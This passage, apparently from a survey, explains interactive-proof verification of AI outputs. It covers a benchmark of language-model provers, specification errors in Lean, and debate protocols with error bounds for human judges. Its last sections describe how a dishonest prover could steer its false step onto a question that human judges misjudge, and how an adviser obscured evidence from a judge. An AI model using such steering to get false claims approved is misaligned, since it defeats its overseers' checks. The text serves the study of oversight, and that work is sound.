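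The proof fails because it requires the bound to hold after every possible history, including one in which the claim has already passed, whereas a measured rate is an average over claims before any history. Zhang and colleagues note that their tests with deceptive provers can't provide a value for q either. They also describe recent methods that calibrate a judge's scores on labelled examples and then accumulate evidence from those scores. The guarantees of these methods hold only to the extent that the examples represent the cases that arise in use.

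The bound on human error has to be just as strict, because a prover could present accurate details in a confusing way that leads the reviewer to misread them. A reviewer's average success rate in a study wouldn't account for this. When the paper was written, nobody had tested whether people can carry out such checks reliably.

### Language-model agents facing sound verifiers

*Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tests how well language models can act as the prover when the verifier is an ordinary program. Its benchmark, Merlin-Bench, has 100 cases from 15 families of problems. In 36 cases the prover sends a single certificate, such as a solution to a logic puzzle. In 40 it has to answer a series of random challenges. The other 24 use existing tools: Lean for mathematical proofs, Dafny for proofs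 about programs, and DRAT for proofs that a logical formula has no solution.

One interactive task is to prove that two networks of points and lines (graphs) are different, no matter how their points are labelled. The verifier secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was. If the graphs are different, a capable prover can always tell. If they are the same, the shuffled graph contains no information about the verifier's choice, so any prover can only guess. A false claim passes 24 independent challenges with probability at most 2^−24. All six interactive families have a proven soundness error below 2^−23, or about one in eight million.

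The table gives the number of cases solved by some of the agents, each with ten minutes per case.

| Agent's model | Certificates (36) | Interactive (40) | Existing tools (24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 |

Every claim in the scored cases was true, so these results measure only completeness. In the interactive tasks, an honest prover either always succeeds or fails with probability below one in ten billion, so rejections are almost never due to the verifier. GPT-5.6-Terra made practical errors in 45% of its interactive runs, such as sending badly formed messages or losing track of the exchange. Advice on carrying out the protocol raised its score from 9 to 14, and a strategy for the particular problem raised it to 22. Stronger models than these existed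 by November.

An agent that made a mistake lost a point, but the mistake could not produce a convincing proof of a false claim. That guarantee applies only to the protocols, and a language-model agent also wrote the verifiers' code. Human reviewers focused more on whether the automatic tests were valid than on the details of the code. A bug in a verifier could make it accept false claims, as in the faulty version of Freivalds' check.

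Sound verifiers also make it possible to test agents on questions that nobody can answer yet. Shu and colleagues propose giving an agent a claim and its opposite, with a point awarded if it proves exactly one of them. They suggest asking whether a certain highly regular graph with 99 points exists, which is still unknown. There is no answer key for such a question, and a learned judge would be least reliable on it.

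### Proof assistants and what the statement means

Lean is a *proof assistant*, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. If it works correctly, its soundness error is 0, so any proof it accepts is valid, whether it comes from a mathematician or from a model that made a million failed attempts.

Shu and colleagues cite an example from September 2026, when OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up in finite time. These equations describe how fluids such as water flow, and a solution blows up if some quantity, such as velocity, becomes infinite. OpenAI published a written proof and a version in Lean. A reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to trust the model, or follow its argument, to know that the formal theorem is true.

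The reader still has to know what the formal theorem means. For Navier–Stokes, this is less simple than it sounds. Consider the flow with velocity (x/(1 − t), −y/(1 − t), 0) and pressure −x²/(1 − t)², for a fluid of density 1. It satisfies the equations exactly, and it is smooth until time t = 1, when the velocity becomes infinite. But it is physically meaningless, because the velocity grows without limit far from the centre and the total energy is infinite from the start. If a formal statement asked only for a smooth solution that blows up and left out the condition of finite energy, this flow would prove it in a few lines. Lean would accept the proof, correctly, and the theorem would be of no interest. (The example is invented, and implies no such flaw in OpenAI's statement.)

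This is a *specification error*, a mismatch between the formal claim and the intended one. Lean can't detect it, because the intended claim exists only in people's minds and in ordinary language. Experts usually guard against it by reading the statement and the definitions it relies on, which are normally far shorter than the proof. They should also check that the proof adds no axioms of its own.

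The guarantee depends on who writes the formal statement as well as on who reads it. If the user finalizes the statement before the prover starts, any mistake in it is accidental, and the prover may or may not be able to exploit it. If a language model translates the user's question into Lean and then proves the result, the guarantee no longer covers the user's question. Training that rewards accepted proofs would also reward translations that are easier to prove. The design then loses its main advantage, because errors in the learned translator can affect soundness.

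The schedule has the same weakness. If the organiser forgets to require time for speakers to walk between buildings, a schedule can pass every check and still be impossible to follow. The records may also be wrong, and as Zhang and colleagues point out, comparing an answer with a source doesn't show whether the source is correct.

### When a person's judgement is part of the check

For many tasks, nobody can write a complete formal statement. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a long legal contract, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. Whether a passage is acceptable depends on human judgement, but no expert has time to judge every passage of every draft.

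Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe such a task as a long computation that sometimes asks a person, modelled as an oracle, a question. In outline, one of two competing provers writes out all the steps, including the answers it expects the person to give, and the other points to a step it considers wrong. The verifier then examines only that step, so under the paper's assumptions the person answers only a constant number of questions. The honest prover needs only a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

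Debate uses competing provers because the best-known theorems about proofs with a single prover, including the PCP theorem, fail in general when the computation can consult an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proposes an alternative that needs only one prover. According to Zhang and colleagues, this alternative also treats human judgements as defining what is correct.

Debate follows the design principle only in part. Its soundness guarantee assumes that the opposing prover is honest and able to find the wrong step, but in practice that prover is a trained model. For use after training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose trusting any answer in which the opponent finds no flaw, without asking a person. If the opponent misses a flaw, the system accepts a false claim. Soundness in prover-estimator debate likewise depends on a well-trained estimator.

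Even with a perfect opponent, a real person is not an oracle. Suppose the debate has soundness error s with ideal answers, the verifier asks q questions, and the person answers any question wrongly with probability at most η, whatever the question and whatever came before. If all q answers are right, the original guarantee applies. The probability that at least one is wrong is at most η added up q times. Therefore

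Pr[a false claim is accepted] ≤ s + qη.

The errors don't have to be independent. Asking few questions protects soundness as well as saving time. With three questions and η = 1%, human error adds at most 3 percentage points. If a person judged all 10,000 steps of a long argument, the bound would be 100, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1.

Small errors can also change which result counts as correct. Suppose a computation asks 10,000 questions, and each answer differs from the ideal one with probability 1/10,000. If the differences are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one answer changes, and in a fragile computation one change can reverse the result. For uncertain judgements, Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that the computation is stable, meaning that if the probability of each answer shifts by at most ε, the probability of the final result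 shifts by at most Kε, for some constant K. A fragile computation, such as judging a contract that one misjudged comma could void, would need a very large K.

The bound s + qη also requires the error rate η to hold for any question, but a developer can usually measure only how often people err on a sample of questions. If the verifier drew its q questions from the same distribution as the sample, the average error would be enough, because the expected number of wrong answers would be q times that average. But in a debate the provers determine the questions. Even if people misjudge only one question in a thousand, a dishonest prover can build its argument so that its one false step is such a question. The honest opponent points to that step, but the person approves it and the false claim is accepted. The actual risk is then 100%, not the 0.3% that the measured error would imply for three questions.

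A design that limits this steering can recover some of the guarantee. If the provers can make any question at most κ times as likely as it was in the sample, human error adds at most qκη. With κ = 10, q = 3 questions and an average error of η = 0.1%, that is 3 percentage points. Random draws from a fixed list give κ = 1, but a prover that can phrase its own steps faces no such limit. Steering also doesn't require much sophistication. In experiments from 2023 that Zhang and colleagues cite, a single adviser argued for an answer and a human judge asked questions. Many of the judge's mistakes happened because the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence.
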